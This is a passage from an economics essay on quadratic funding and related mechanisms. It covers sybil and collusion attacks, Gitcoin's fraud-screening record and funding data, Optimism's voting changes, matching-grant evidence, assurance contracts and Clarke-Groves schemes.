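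Square-root voting is risky wherever one person can cheaply open many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) compared two voting rules for organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Under ordinary voting, votes are proportional to holdings. Under the other rule, which was meant to weaken rich voters, votes equal the square root of each holding. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker could match all the honest votes under the square-root rule by spreading $74,900 over many accounts. Matching them under ordinary voting would cost about 4,000 times as much. If the attacker kept the $74,900 in one account, the square-root rule would give them only 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. The calculation assumes that honest voters don't respond to the attack.

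Real people can also collude, though they have reason to cheat one another. Suppose a hundred friends each give $1,000 to a sham project at $\alpha = 0.1$ and share what it receives. The project gets $1.09 million, and each friend ends up $9,900 ahead. A friend who gives nothing but still takes a share ends up $10,692 ahead, so the scheme tends to fail unless the members can check each other's gifts. Buterin and colleagues therefore want gifts to be secret enough that donors couldn't prove where their money went even if they wanted to.

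Two project owners can collude more simply by backing each other. Suppose each has 100 to give and there is no limit on matching funds. If both give everything to their own projects, each project gets 100. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that if both split their money evenly between the two projects, each gets 200. If one owner splits the money but the other gives all 100 to their own project, the cheater's project gets 291 and the partner's gets 50. But projects can enter repeated rounds, so an owner who cheats in one may find no partner in the next.

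### What happened on Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform for funding software connected with the Ethereum blockchain, has run the largest trial of quadratic funding. Sponsors fill a pool, donors give to approved projects for a couple of weeks, and Gitcoin scales the matches to fit the pool, so cheating takes money from other projects and not from the sponsors. According to Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap*, the programme had distributed more than $64 million to over 3,500 projects by late 2024.

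| Round | Matching money | Gifts | Donors | Match per $1 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | $25,000 | $13,242 | 126 | $1.89 |
| March 2021 | $500,000 | $1.3 million | 12,000 | $0.38 |
| June 2022 | $3.2 million | $1.7 million | 44,886 | $1.88 |
| Late 2024 | $1.5 million | $294,972 | 28,190 | $5.15 |
| April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | $6.30 |
| October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | $8.18 |

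Cheating increased as the amount of money grew. In the March 2021 round, people opened several accounts under similar names, entered the same project more than once and impersonated a real project to collect its donations (Gitcoin 2022). Some projects promised free tokens to anyone who donated. Software flagged 1,995 donors as suspicious, and removing them would have moved about $33,000 between projects. Gitcoin had no time to check which of them had cheated, so it calculated each project's payment with and without them and paid the higher amount. Its sponsors covered the difference.

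By June 2022 the software and reviewers were flagging 16,073 of 44,886 donors, and Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that this kept the flagged accounts from directing $879,000 of matching money. Many of these accounts belonged to people who wanted free tokens and had no interest in the projects. But Gitcoin's sampling put the number of fake accounts at about 9,900. If that estimate is right, Gitcoin wrongly flagged at least 6,000 genuine donors. It had cut back on human checks to save $10,000 to $15,000. In the next round it flagged 23 per cent of donors and withheld $285,000, according to its *GR15 Fraud Report*.

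Gitcoin could instead have demanded proof of identity, but that shuts out honest people who can't or won't provide it. So a system designed to fund goods without excluding anyone from them came to need a way to screen donors.

Sponsors also gained more say over how their money was used. *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* describes how they moved from giving to a common fund to funding separate pools for their own communities or chosen causes. Before the September 2022 round, such pools made up at least $2.2 million of the roughly $2.6 million committed.

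Since 2024, donations have fallen much faster than matching money. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* attributes this to donor fatigue, volatile markets and, for October 2025, a narrower choice of projects on a new website. The fall probably overstates the loss of real supporters, since many earlier donors gave in the hope of receiving tokens. Gitcoin supplied $1.175 million for the whole autumn 2025 programme and partners added about $632,500, but only about a sixth of the total went through quadratic funding. *Mapping Problems to Capital* concluded that the formula alone does not reliably fund critical work that takes a long time or is hard to explain. Work on OpenSSL before 2014 would have fitted that description.

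Gitcoin shut its software business in May 2025, after reporting that its costs had exceeded its revenue for some time. Gitcoin (2026) announced that it was also ending the grants programme and replacing it with monthly funding campaigns.

Another Ethereum fund, run by the blockchain network Optimism, dropped quadratic voting sooner. It pays projects for work they have already done, and a chosen group of voters divides the money. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund used quadratic voting once, then the average vote, then variants of the median. Fake accounts were not a concern, but under the quadratic rule two voters who backed each other's projects could each raise their voting power by 41 per cent. If the average left out people who gave a project nothing, opponents could lower it by giving almost nothing.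 Five opponents could cut a project's average by a third if ten people had voted for it.

### Donors who care about one another

Quadratic funding also overfunds projects when donors are honest but care about their neighbours' benefit as well as their own, because the formula already corrects for selfishness. Suppose each household in the first village gives each neighbour's gain 1 per cent of the weight it gives its own. Spending on the lamps rises from 625 to about 2,475, and the village's net gain falls from 625 to about 12. If the pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects.

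For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who ran Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. Donors didn't have time to read every description, so they picked projects they knew, and a project could gain more from marketing than from better software.

The remedy was to base the match on agreement between different groups of donors. Gitcoin had little information about its users, so it treated everyone who gave to a given project as a group. A project's match now depends on support from people who otherwise give to different projects, and a project whose donors give to nothing else gets no match. This reduces the influence of fans and simple fake accounts, but one interviewee pointed out that it also penalises donors who independently conclude that the same few projects are best.

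Between late 2023 and 2025, organisers used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 rounds. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight interviewees thought the new rule divided money better, but four feared that it gave people less reason to take part, since a small gift no longer guaranteed a large match. The new rule also did better than the original formula in simulations, but these had only 25 people and one project with unlimited matching money, conditions quite unlike Gitcoin's. Weyl helped to invent both rules, and people who volunteer to run rounds may see the rules differently from the projects that lost money.

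### Ordinary matching

Many sponsors promise to add a dollar for every dollar given, which halves the price of the good for a selfish donor. To reach the efficient level, a sponsor would have to add about 41 units for every unit given in the first village, and 59 in the lopsided village. The sponsor would need to know the households' preferences to choose the right ratio, whereas the quadratic formula sets it automatically.

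Evidence on ordinary matching casts some doubt on whether donors respond to the size of the match. In 2007 Dean Karlan and John List published an experiment in which an American political charity wrote to about 50,000 past donors. Offering a match raised the share who gave by 22 per cent and the money raised per letter by 19 per cent. But a match of two or three dollars for each dollar given brought in no more than a match of one dollar.

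The theory of quadratic funding assumes that people respond to very large differences in the match. Gitcoin's volunteers said donors were excited that a dollar might bring a project $100, so the charity's donors may have ignored the ratio only because three to one was too small to matter. Or people may like having a match without calculating what it adds. In that case quadratic funding could still divide a sponsor's money sensibly among projects, but it would not show how much funding is efficient.

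### Pledges, with and without a bonus

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use assurance contracts, which collect pledges only if the total reaches a target. These contracts need no sponsor. In the village, for example, each of the thirty keen households could pledge 26.67 on these terms. But a household that expects the others to fall short gains nothing by pledging, so a campaign can fail just because people expect it to.

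In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that if a campaign failed, the organiser should pay the people who had signed. Suppose the contract needs all thirty signatures and the organiser promises each signer 2. A household that signs gains 3.33 if the other 29 sign and 2 if any of them refuses, while one that doesn't sign gets nothing either way. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all thirty sign and the organiser never has to pay. The organiser could charge each household 27 and keep a profit of 10 for taking the risk.

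The argument works only if every signature is needed. If 27 were enough, households would be tempted not to sign, which is why the bonus hardly helped in Forethought's calculation. The organiser must also know which households are keen and what they would pay. A lukewarm household might sign only to collect the bonus, and would lose heavily if the lamp project went ahead.

In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that bonuses could raise the success rate of campaigns by half or more. Paying only those who pledged early worked as well as paying everyone and cost less. Part of the benefit came from showing later donors that the target was within reach. The players knew exactly what the project was worth to them and could easily understand the rules, so the effect may be smaller for software that few people understand.

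### Why Clarke and Groves schemes are seldom used

Clarke and Groves designed their schemes so that each person does best by telling the truth whatever anyone else says, which is a stronger guarantee than quadratic funding offers. The schemes are vulnerable to collusion, which is one reason they remain rare. They are also risky for participants. Suppose one of the sixty households in the lopsided village would really gain 100 from the lamps instead of 4, after paying its 8. Its report tips the decision, so it owes an extra tax of 84, which it could not have predicted without knowing everyone else's reports.

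The village can't share out the 84 in tax either. If it did, an opponent who would lose 8 could report a loss of 20, which would raise the tax to 96 without stopping the lamps. The money has to leave the village to keep people honest.

If people may refuse to take part, the scheme runs short of money instead. In the first village, a truthful scheme that leaves no household worse off would charge each household only the amount by which the cost of the lamps exceeds their value to all the other households. The lamps cost 800 and are worth at least 1,220 to any 99 households, so no household would pay anything and a sponsor would have to pay the whole 800.

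*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) shows that a designer can't avoid such deficits on average but can limit the worst one. In a sale between one buyer and one seller, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its method cuts the largest possible subsidy from 1 to a quarter. The method extends to public goods, but it still needs a sponsor, and a town that can levy taxes can decide more simply by voting.
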